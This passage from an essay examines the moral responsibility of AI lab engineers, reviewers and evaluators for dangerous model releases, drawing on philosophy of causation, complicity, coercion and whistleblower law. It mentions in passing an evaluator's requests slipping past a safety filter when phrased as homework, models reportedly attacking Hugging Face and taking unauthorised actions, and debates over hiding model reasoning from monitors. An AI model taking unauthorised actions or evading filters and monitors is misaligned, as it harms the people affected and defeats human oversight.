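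Because of the word "realistically", people aren't to blame for failing to bring about things that were never going to happen. In another of their examples, Joan wants to attend a wedding with two friends, but one is going to a concert instead. The other will attend only if all three do, so Joan goes to the cinema with her. Joan can blame herself for missing the wedding, but hardly for the three of them not being there together. An evaluator may likewise be responsible for her own silence but not for her whole department's failure to protest, if she had good reason to think the department would not have joined her.

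Alternatives must also be reasonable. A driver who hands over his car to an armed man is not responsible for the bank robbery that follows, because nobody could fairly demand that he risk his life to keep the car.

A larger difficulty is how the account treats knowledge. Braham and van Hees assume that everybody knows which combinations of actions lead to which outcomes, and is uncertain only about what the others will do. That fits the voting rule. It does not fit the hospital, because no reviewer knew that releasing the model would lead to a death. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, works instead with the probabilities that the person herself assigned before she acted. (He wants a definition that an AI system could also use, but his examples are mostly about human assassins.)

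Beckers also thinks Braham and van Hees have their priorities wrong. Under their account, put in terms of probability, responsibility depends on whether a person made it as unlikely as possible that she would be a cause. Beckers imagines an assassin who can flip a switch that makes a bomb certain to explode. If he leaves it alone, there is a 60% chance that a second assassin will set the bomb off anyway. The bomb is wired so that one detonator works only while his switch is off. As a result, he has a 60% chance of being a cause of the explosion if he does nothing and only a 40% chance if he flips the switch. He flips it, and the bomb explodes because of him. He did what he could to avoid being a cause, but he raised the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

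Beckers concludes that reducing the chance of the harm takes priority over reducing the chance of being a cause of it. A person who caused an outcome is responsible for it if she believed that some other action would have made it less likely. Even if no action would have changed the likelihood, she is responsible if she could have made herself less likely to be a cause. He adds this second rule for cases like a firing squad of ten trained soldiers, each of whom is sure that the prisoner will die anyway. Without the rule, none of them would be responsible, which he finds unacceptable.

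The order of the rules matters for a reviewer who wants no part in a bad release. Suppose she has doubts about a model and gives up her seat on the panel to a deputy who approves everything. Her vote can no longer contribute to a bad release, but a bad release has become more likely, which counts against her on Beckers's view. An engineer who stays and repairs a filter she wishes somebody else had written has the better case, even though her name will be on it if it fails.

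His account also allows for degrees of responsibility. A person's degree of responsibility is the amount by which her action raised the chance of the outcome, plus α times the amount by which it raised her chance of being a cause, where α is a weight he leaves open. For a reviewer who approves, this gives 0.26 + 0.92α when colleagues object 30% of the time and 0.014 + α when they object 5% of the time. If α is zero, the reviewer with stricter colleagues is about 20 times as responsible as the other. If α is one, the figures are 1.18 and 1.01. People who disagree about how far "it would have happened anyway" reduces blame could be disagreeing about α, which they can't settle mathematically. Beckers thinks blame requires responsibility in this sense, but also depends on how good or bad the outcome was, what the alternative would have been, and how burdensome it would have been to act otherwise.

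Some contributions turn out not to be causes, as when John pressed the button after somebody had cut the wire. Similarly, if the criminal had got into the hospital with a stolen password and never used the model, the engineer would still have been careless in building her filter, but the filter would have played no part in what happened to the patient.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Each reviewer could point to approvals that the others had actually given. An engineer who says that the lab would have hired somebody else is pointing to a person who never acted, which makes it harder for her to deny that she was a cause. Similarly, an assassin who shoots his victim is the killer even if another assassin was standing by in case he missed.

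The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed excuses of both kinds in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, which concerns tiny contributions, a hundred armed bandits want to steal the lunches of a hundred villagers but feel uneasy about it. Instead of each taking one villager's lunch, they each take one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers still lose their entire lunches. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice have to count for something.

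Much of the work in pretraining is like the theft of the beans. Imagine that a hundred researchers each raise a model's success rate at breaking into computers by a third of a percentage point. None of them could detect her own effect in a test, but together they have raised the rate by 33 points. If what they did together was wrong, each researcher needs a better defence than that her part was small. She may well have one, because the same improvements probably also make the model better at repairing software, whereas the theft of the beans benefited only the bandits.

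The claim that someone else would have done the same work is harder to answer, because it may be true. According to the student notes on Thompson, he thought this excuse usually fails for officials, with two exceptions. It may be acceptable if the fault or its consequences are fairly harmless. It may also work when a person adds that somebody else would have done worse, as in the case of Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post to keep it from a more willing replacement. But Gerstein was claiming that staying was right, which is no longer an excuse, and such a claim needs evidence about who the replacement would have been and what staying achieved.

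Engineers at frontier labs will often overestimate how replaceable they are. Few people can do some of these jobs, so a vacancy may last for months, and a replacement may be slower or less careful. The replacement also has to leave another job, perhaps at a rival lab or building safeguards. The total effect of refusing is therefore rarely zero, but it is very hard to estimate. A lab that appeals to marginal risk has the same difficulty, because it has to guess what its competitors would do.

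Even if the engineer is right that someone else would take her place, the excuse covers too many people. It would also clear her replacement, who could say that somebody else was next in line. As with the firing squad, a lab with enough applicants could then do anything without any employee being responsible.

Glover also considered the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's reply that a person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world but can make sure it does not come through him. Many people admire this stance, but it has the same weakness as trying to avoid being a cause of harm. Someone who cares mainly about what comes through her may do less good than someone willing to be involved. An engineer's replaceability matters when she is deciding whether to take or keep a job, but it matters less to blame once the harm is done. It is then more useful to ask why she acted. An engineer who took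 a post because she honestly expected the next candidate to be careless deserves a different judgement from one who thought of the next candidate only after the accident.

### A launch that nobody supported

Even with the NESS test, it is sometimes hard to find an individual at fault. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes three workers who must decide whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device. Their rules have them vote separately on whether there is a serious danger, whether the device works, and whether the loss of pay is bearable, rather than on the purchase itself. They buy the device if a majority says yes to each question. Each worker answers no to a different question and yes to the other two. All three questions therefore pass by two votes to one, and the group buys a device that none of its members wanted to buy. Pettit concludes that the group can be responsible even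 though no member is.

Three reviewers could approve a launch that each of them opposes if they voted separately on whether the testing was thorough, the filter good enough and the monitoring adequate. If each reviewer opposed the launch because of a single doubt, and each doubt concerned a different question, every question would pass by two votes to one and the launch would go ahead.

Braham and van Hees reply that all three workers contributed to the result by voting as they did, which Pettit leaves out. If a worker could reasonably have voted no on every question, against her real opinion, to block the purchase, then each had a way to avoid being a cause and all three are responsible. Otherwise none is, and Pettit is right. Braham and van Hees lean towards thinking that voters who are there as experts ought to answer questions of fact honestly.

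That seems correct for launch reviewers, since a safety review would soon be worthless if people misreported their findings to get the result they wanted. But without misreporting anything, any of the reviewers could have announced that she opposed the launch as a whole, or asked for a final vote on it. Pettit assumes that his workers could not have been expected to foresee the result of their procedure. People who sit on such a panel month after month, and whoever designed it, have less of an excuse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes an overall recommendation, which should make this outcome less likely there.

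### Complicity

An engineer who had no vote may still feel that she had some part in a bad release, and accounts that base responsibility on causation can have trouble explaining why. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher of law Christopher Kutz bases responsibility on intentional participation instead. His leading example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew's bombs made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz thinks every crew member is still accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally took part in the raid. On his view, a person is accountable for a group's wrong if she intended to do her share of the group's act, even if her share made no difference and she did not want the harm.

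On Kutz's account, a researcher who adjusted the training data took part in making the model and, if she expected the lab to release it, in its release. So neither the size of her part nor the number of people waiting to replace her excuses her.

The usual objection is that this blames too many people. The lab's recruiters, accountants and cooks also contribute, and its shareholders and customers pay for everything. Braham and van Hees cite the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who complained in 1948 that collective responsibility implicates everyone in everyone else's actions, so that praise and blame fall indiscriminately. Passing a group's guilt down to its members carries the same danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* treats that step as a separate controversy from whether groups can be guilty at all. Membership is too broad a test, and so is having benefited,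 since nearly everyone with shares at a successful lab would count as responsible.

Kutz's defenders can reply that accountability can call for different responses from different people. A cook at the lab might only need to feel some unease about where she works, while the person who approved the launch owes an explanation or an apology. This is sensible, but it means that something besides participation has to determine how much blame each person deserves. The most likely factors are what each person knew and what each could have changed, and Kutz's account was meant to avoid relying on the second.

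A better way to limit complicity is to describe the group's act more narrowly, as Thompson does with outcomes. The cook takes part in running a company, but not in releasing a particular model with a filter that people had reason to doubt, because she has no intentions about the filter. The filter engineer does take part in that release, and so does a reviewer who has read the report. An evaluator who argued against the launch took part in testing the model, but it would be odd to say that she took part in the decision to ignore her tests.

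The engineers' complicity also depends on which wrong they are supposed to share. They released a model together, but nobody at the lab was working with the criminal who attacked the hospital. If the release was reckless, the engineers who knew enough to see that are complicit in it, and the patient's death is part of what made it serious. If the lab had taken every reasonable precaution, the engineers shared in no wrong, and only the criminal is responsible for the attack.

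The causal accounts are hard to defend as more selective, because if omissions can be causes, the NESS test also spreads responsibility widely. Braham and van Hees mention a neighbour who promises to water a plant and forgets, and the plant dies. His failure to water it passes the test, but so does the Queen of England's, since her watering it would also have saved it. They exclude the Queen by leaving her out of the game they analyse, because nobody expected her to do anything. At a lab, thousands of people failed to object to any given launch. The reviewer's silence differs from a salesman's because objecting was her job.

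### If outcomes are irrelevant to blame

All of these accounts try to connect the engineer to the harm. Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, agrees with Khoury that blame needs no such connection. According to responsibility internalism, how much praise or blame a person deserves depends only on factors internal to her. These include her awareness and her control over what she does, but not the results of her actions. Demirtas thinks that causal contributions do vary in size, so an engineer may be right that hers was tiny, but he doesn't think that blame is proportionate to the size of the contribution.

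According to internalism, the five reviewers' blame does not depend on whether one approval was decisive, whether a replacement was waiting, or whether the criminal ever found the flaw.

The view also implies that nobody is responsible for what an AI system does, because its behaviour is at best a consequence of what people did. Demirtas accepts this and argues that it is less alarming than it sounds. Older technologies leave the same gap in responsibility, and a lab may still owe the hospital compensation, or deserve punishment, when no one is to blame for the death. This might not satisfy the patient's family, who are likely to feel that the reviewers should answer for the death. Under internalism, they can blame the reviewers only for how they made a decision.

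The probabilities still matter under internalism because what a reviewer believed about her influence is internal to her. Suppose two reviewers are equally sure that a model is dangerous, and both approve it to avoid an argument. The first thinks her objection would have about a one in four chance of stopping the release, and the second thinks about one in seventy. By her own estimate, the first reviewer gave up a much better chance of preventing the harm for the same reason, so an internalist can blame her more, even if both reviewers were wrong about the odds.

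## Whether an engineer is free to refuse, object or leave

The two reviewers who approved a dangerous model to avoid an argument had little to lose by objecting. But an engineer who would lose her job, her right to stay in the country or a fortune in shares if she objected may have an excuse for going along with a release that she helped to cause. The strength of that excuse depends on whether she controlled her own decision and how much she would have lost by deciding differently.

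### Control over one's own act

In their influential book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person has this kind of control when the process that led to her act is her own and responds to reasons. If somebody hypnotised her into signing a report, the process was not her own. To respond to reasons, she must be able to recognise reasons for acting otherwise, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. There must also be some situation in which she would act otherwise because she had a good enough reason to.

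Suppose an engineer reads test results and signs a report saying that a filter works. If she would have refused to sign had the results been much worse, she was responding to reasons when she signed. If she signs forty such reports a week without reading them, she might have signed whatever the results were. Her control over the fortieth signature is weak, but people can still blame her for letting the habit form.

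Fischer and Ravizza think a person can be responsible for an act even if she could not have done otherwise. In a story that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969, a man decides to do something for his own reasons. Unknown to him, somebody else is ready to manipulate him if he shows any sign of changing his mind. The man could not have avoided the act, but nobody interfered, and he still seems responsible for it. Braham and van Hees, who require a reasonable alternative, would have more trouble blaming him. The disagreement rarely matters at a lab, where an engineer can almost always decline to sign and the only doubt is how much she would lose by refusing.

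Someone who signs under threat usually still controls her decision, because she has recognized a strong reason to sign and acted on it. Any excuse she has comes from what she would lose by refusing, as it does for a driver who hands his car to an armed man.

### Threats, pressure and forgone pay

In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers. Refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than she would otherwise have been, while refusing an offer does not. People can disagree about what "otherwise" means, and a common answer compares her position with what she is entitled to. A manager who threatens to make a false report to the immigration authorities unless an engineer signs is coercing her. A manager who makes it known that people who delay launches don't get promoted is pressuring her. If she would lose next year's shares by resigning now, she is only forgoing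 pay she hasn't yet earned.

Two departures show why the difference between vested and unvested shares matters. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested equity and his freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI was threatening to take away shares he already owned. He still refused to sign the lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. NDTV reports that employees had to stay for six months before their stock vested, so leaving cost him money even though nobody had threatened him.

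Even coercion excuses someone only up to a point, because what it is fair to ask of her depends on the harm she would otherwise help cause. The threat of dismissal might excuse an engineer for staying quiet about a filter that lets spam through, but it would not excuse her for hiding a test result showing that the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

Ordinary career pressure usually reduces a person's blame without removing it, and the extent depends on her circumstances. Someone in the United States on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing her job, while a colleague with citizenship and savings could take a year off. Losing pay is the weakest mitigating factor. Wanting to protect her bonus may explain why an engineer signed a misleading report, but it doesn't make her look any better. An engineer who keeps a well-paid job and does it honestly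 needs no excuse unless the job itself is wrong.

### What engineers say it costs to speak up

Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist, interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to. They blamed deadlines, commercial pressure, tick-box compliance and rewards for speed over rigour. Vlasceanu says they worked in places where raising concerns "costs you professionally". The study calls the result "compliance theatre", in which an organisation produces documents that signal ethical commitment but doesn't consistently act on them.

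The university's summary does not give the number of interviews or mention frontier labs. The method is also open to bias, since engineers describing their own workplaces have some reason to blame the organisation. The interviews are good evidence that engineers expect to suffer for speaking up, but not of how often this happens. The researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that people who raise ethical issues at technology companies take on great personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* argues that AI researchers often lack the institutional power to influence how others deploy their work, including in military and surveillance systems.

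The Manchester researchers describe the engineers as having "ethical awareness without ethical agency". An engineer who sees the problem can't plead ignorance, so her excuse has to be that she wasn't free to act. If her manager deleted the safeguard from the product, she had no control over whether it shipped. But if she never proposed it because she expected a poor appraisal, she had that control and decided that the consequences for her were too serious. That decision may have been reasonable, but she has to justify it rather than claim she had no choice.

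### Whom the law protects

An engineer has less to fear from speaking up if the law forbids her employer to punish her for it. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that this was no help to them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Three newer measures deal with AI directly:

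| | Who has protection | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
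| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to respond properly to a specific danger | Not passed |

Under SB 53, an evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities qualifies for whistleblower protection almost by definition, and the filter engineer probably does too. A pretraining researcher probably doesn't, even though she might be the first to notice that a model is learning something alarming. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, a threshold about as high as OpenAI's own. The filter engineer's worry about one hospital would not meet that threshold, but a worry that the same flaw could shut down a hundred hospitals might.

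Under SB 53, if a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This applies only if she reported to certain recipients, who include the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, and managers or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. Journalists and private safety organisations are not among them.

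The European rules protect far more people, if they have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a reckless release could be a breach worth reporting. The directive also protects people who go to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It depends on the national laws of EU countries, and an engineer employed in San Francisco may find it very hard to use those laws against her employer.

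The American bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would do most for engineers who fear a danger that is still lawful. It went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill's sponsor, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. The bill has supporters in both parties, so somebody may well reintroduce it, but an engineer deciding today can't rely on that.

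### Refusing a task

The effect of a refusal depends on what the engineer refuses to do. If she won't sign a statement that the filter works, she avoids misleading the Safety Advisory Group, whatever the lab does next. If she won't work on the filter at all, the lab may launch with a worse one. A pretraining researcher who refuses to join a training run keeps out of it, but her colleagues will probably carry on without her.

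An engineer who refuses to work on a release may face only an awkward conversation, or she may lose her job, since most American employers can dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. California protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, but it gives much less protection to those who refuse a lawful task because they think it is reckless. There is little public evidence about how often refusal works, partly because a manager can quietly give the task to somebody else. It should work best for someone with rare skills, whose refusal might delay a launch by weeks, and for someone who refuses early enough that the lab can still change its plans.

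### Objecting inside the lab

Objecting to colleagues and managers is usually the easiest way to try to change a decision. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that debates about safety happen every day and are "often spirited and highly critical". But objections sometimes fail. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before those models attacked Hugging Face. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites The New York Times and is described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

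OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the attack and said they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the warning was worth acting on, though it doesn't prove that better monitoring would have caught the attack at the time, because the company had the benefit of hindsight. If the account in the letter is accurate, the two employees had done much of what anyone could ask of them, and the executives can't claim that nobody told them.

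Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, raised concerns that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. It is hard to tell how much his objection influenced either decision.

The risks to objectors are also hard to measure. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the dangers of highly capable AI. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, point out that almost nobody can prove a firing like this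 was retaliation, but it is equally hard for outsiders to rule retaliation out.

### Reporting outside the lab

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes what led to the firings. Balesni had been arguing against new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the idea with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. After a news site published details of how OpenAI's latest model worked, the company began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones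 and found disappearing messages turned on in some chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation found a further "significant breach of trust", and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI explained his dismissal only verbally, citing how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it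 at once.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own account. Both versions can be partly true, since an employer may enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Woo and Palazzolo reported in 2024 that OpenAI had fired two other researchers, one of them from a safety team, over alleged leaks.

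Korbak says that former colleagues at OpenAI are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. If an engineer still at OpenAI shares that fear and has good grounds for it, her silence is less blameworthy, even if OpenAI fired the three researchers for entirely proper reasons. SB 53 would not reassure her much. The three researchers' work may well have made them covered employees, but the law does not protect reports to METR or Redwood.

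Reporting a concern outside the company can work, as Kokotajlo's case shows. His demand was narrow, the press could explain it in a sentence, and OpenAI could meet it without delaying a model. A report that a launch is unsafe is harder for outsiders to check, and the company would have to do much more to address it. The philosopher Richard De George argued that an employee has a duty to go public only if she has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm. On his view, an engineer with a strong suspicion but no documents may speak out if the danger is serious and she has tried the internal channels, but she is not to blame if she keeps quiet.

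### Resigning

An engineer can resign without permission, and California law voids most agreements that would stop her from joining a competitor. If she does resign, she loses her salary, her unvested shares, and her access to the lab's models and meetings. She can often find another well-paid job soon, so her loss of influence may matter more than the lost money.

Of about 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, only around 16 remained by August 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team, said he left partly because the team had been "struggling for compute".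 OpenAI closed the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Leike joined Anthropic, so the field didn't lose his expertise, but OpenAI had fewer people in a position to object to its next launch.

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 got far more attention. A New York Times report in the Irish Times said that staff at several labs discussed it in group chats and urged executives to pause development. Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman agreed. But the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people inside the labs, and two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon's statements. His resignation may have mattered mainly because so many colleagues were ready to say the same thing.

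### Acting together

A single employee may be unable to stop a release, but a Brookings essay suggests that the people who build AI could organise. OpenAI's staff had already done so in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him, and he returned within days. Several prominent safety researchers appear not to have signed. Getting 95% of a lab to oppose a profitable launch would be much harder than getting them to support a chief executive's return.

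In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for ways to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees.

Several things the signatories wanted happened over the next two months. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and executives began to talk publicly about "pacing" AI research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, writes that the pauses came partly in response to growing concerns, which she illustrates with the letter. But she also says the labs paused to investigate incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. Those incidents could have prompted both the letter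 and the pauses. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, about a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

The executives' use of "pacing", the signatories' own term, is better evidence that the letter had some influence, but a company can easily borrow a word. To show that the letter caused the pauses, someone would need internal messages in which executives discussed it, or a comparison with a lab that had similar incidents but few signatories.

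The letter may also have weakened one excuse for not protesting, because an engineer can less reasonably believe that nobody would join her once well over a thousand people have signed it. She still doesn't know how many of them would do something riskier than signing, such as refusing to work on a particular model.

Engineers can use a conditional promise to find out whether enough colleagues would join them in refusing. For example, 200 engineers could each agree to refuse work on a model if at least 150 of the others do the same. Nobody has to take the risk of refusing alone, and if enough people join, the group can delay a launch that no member could have delayed by herself. An engineer who turns down such an agreement for no good reason can't excuse herself by saying that she was powerless alone. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can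 be to blame for failing to organise when the need is obvious. Engineers who work together every day are far better able to organise, although the first person to suggest it still takes a larger risk than those who agree later.

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stay to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Employees may also find it easier than their employers do to call for a slowdown across the industry, because the labs fear that an agreement among themselves would break competition law. American labour law protects many employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, and its protection is less clear for a strike over what a model might do to the public.

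### The case for staying and the case for leaving

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. He explains his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to try. But he also thinks that a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and giving credible evidence of danger. He tentatively thinks the good Anthropic does this way outweighs its contribution to the race between labs.

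His argument does not depend on that view. He accepts that an employee should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever her employer is doing. If the employer does more harm than good, so will she, unless her particular work counteracts the harm. He believes some safety researchers' work does this, even at organisations he thinks are more likely to be harmful than Anthropic.

Almost anyone at a lab can describe her work as the exception. A pretraining researcher can say that she makes the model more reliable, and a salesman can say that his sales fund the safety team. Carlsmith recognises that his judgement could go wrong in several ways, including through the influence of colleagues, his financial interest, and the trust in the company that his presence might wrongly encourage. Before he started, he agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI as long as he spoke only for himself,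 and that the company would approve only what he wrote about his work there. He said he would treat losing this freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. Announcing such a condition in advance makes it harder to explain away later, and an engineer who can't think of anything that would make her leave should be suspicious of her reasons for staying.

Coxon quit after about three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". The case for leaving is stronger for him than for Carlsmith, because pretraining research directly makes models more capable. If the race itself is the danger, a good pretraining researcher can hardly avoid adding to it.

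Later, in a conversation at Stanford University, Coxon said he was not sure he had made the right decision and might have had more impact by "staying and doing safety research". He did not rule out going back to a lab. His doubt is therefore about whether he should have moved to safety research within the company, not whether he should have continued with pretraining. Many engineers may have the same option and overlook it when they think only about staying in their current role or leaving the company.

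He also claimed that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" because they fear a mass exodus. If he is right, the threat of leaving gives engineers some power while they still work at a lab, but so far it has mostly produced statements. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and careers, is more hopeful. He argues that staff objections and public criticism have achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort involved, because many people at the labs want to do the right thing and the companies are afraid of losing talent.

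Whether a person leaves or stays doesn't settle what they are to blame for. Coxon is still responsible for the models he helped train before he resigned, and Carlsmith's decision to stay would not make him complicit in a launch he took no part in.

### Equity

Shares give an engineer a reason to keep quiet as well as a reason to stay. If her lab delays a model on her advice, she may lose money along with everyone else. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now, while trying to arrange his life so that he could afford both to leave Anthropic and to see its stock fall. He gave weight to what he might donate and to his own security and freedom. The case for taking cash instead is stronger for someone whose job is to judge whether a model is safe, because other people need to be able to trust her judgement. Shares can occasionally help an objector, though, because colleagues she asks to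 accept a costly delay can see that she would lose money too.

Coxon kept his OpenAI shares after he left. When the Stanford professor Robert Reich asked him why, he answered "I like money, bro", and agreed that it was "blood money". He added that he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. This damages his credibility with some listeners, but it doesn't make his warning less accurate. He was also speaking against the interests of a company whose shares he still held.

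The same shares can also give an engineer enough money to resign. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 raised $81 billion and made millionaires of nearly all its 5,300 employees, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Once they can sell their shares, few of them will be able to say that they can't afford to leave or to risk being fired for objecting. A contractor who tests the same models for an hourly wage may still have that excuse.

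## What an engineer is in a position to know

An engineer who could have refused without great hardship may still have an excuse if she did not know what she was helping to release. People in different jobs see different things, so this excuse may apply to only some of those who worked on a launch. Suppose a pretraining researcher added a large collection of code and security reports to the training data of the model that helped a criminal get into a hospital's network, because this made the model better at programming. Months later, an evaluator tested how well it could break into computers, and in a few runs her requests got past the filter when she phrased them as homework.

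### Four kinds of awareness

In the treadmill case, there were four things John might need to be aware of before anyone could blame him: his act, its moral significance, its consequences and his alternatives. The researcher and the evaluator differ in how aware they are of each.

Being aware of an act means knowing the facts about it that matter morally. The researcher knew she was adding code to a dataset. She may not have known that she was making a model better at attacking hospitals, because nobody can tell a model's future abilities from its data, and the tests came long after she had moved on to other work. The evaluator can less easily claim this kind of ignorance, because if she reports the average score and leaves out the homework runs, she knows what she is omitting.

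She might reply that she didn't *know* the filter was weak, since a few odd runs could be a fluke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the philosopher Gideon Rosen that counts against this reply. A man buys arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar instead, puts it in his wife's tea and kills her. He had no good grounds for thinking the powder was arsenic, so he didn't know that it was, but he seems no less blameworthy for that. Many philosophers conclude that a true belief is enough for blame, though some insist that the belief must also be reasonable. An evaluator who believes that the filter leaks, and certifies it anyway, can't defend herself by pointing out how thin her evidence was. (She does have to believe it. Most people have passing worries before a launch.)

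Philosophers disagree more sharply about moral significance. Rosen and Zimmerman think that to be blameworthy, a person must believe that what she is doing is wrong. Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert think she need only be aware of the features that make it wrong, such as the danger to other people. Suppose the evaluator has only ever worked where everyone trims awkward results, and thinks the practice is acceptable, but realises that leaving out the homework runs could let a dangerous model through. Harman can blame her for leaving them out, but Zimmerman can do so only if the evaluator is somehow at fault for her moral outlook.

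The pretraining researcher may well have seen something bad in her work. But the same data made the model better at repairing software, and she may have thought the work was good on balance. Zimmerman's side of the argument requires her to believe that the act is wrong overall, not just in one respect.

Neil Levy holds that a person is blameworthy only if she believed she had other options and understood what they meant. An evaluator who sends results to the safety review every week knows she could ask for more time. A researcher in her second month may not know that any employee at OpenAI can ask for a summary of the test results, or may think the choice of data was settled before she arrived. Sartorio thinks such a belief excuses someone only if it affected her decision. Suppose the evaluator believes that the reporting software rejects any report with failed runs in it, but she leaves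 the failed runs out only because she wants to go home. On Sartorio's view, her belief about the software does not excuse her, because it played no part in her decision.

### How specific foresight has to be

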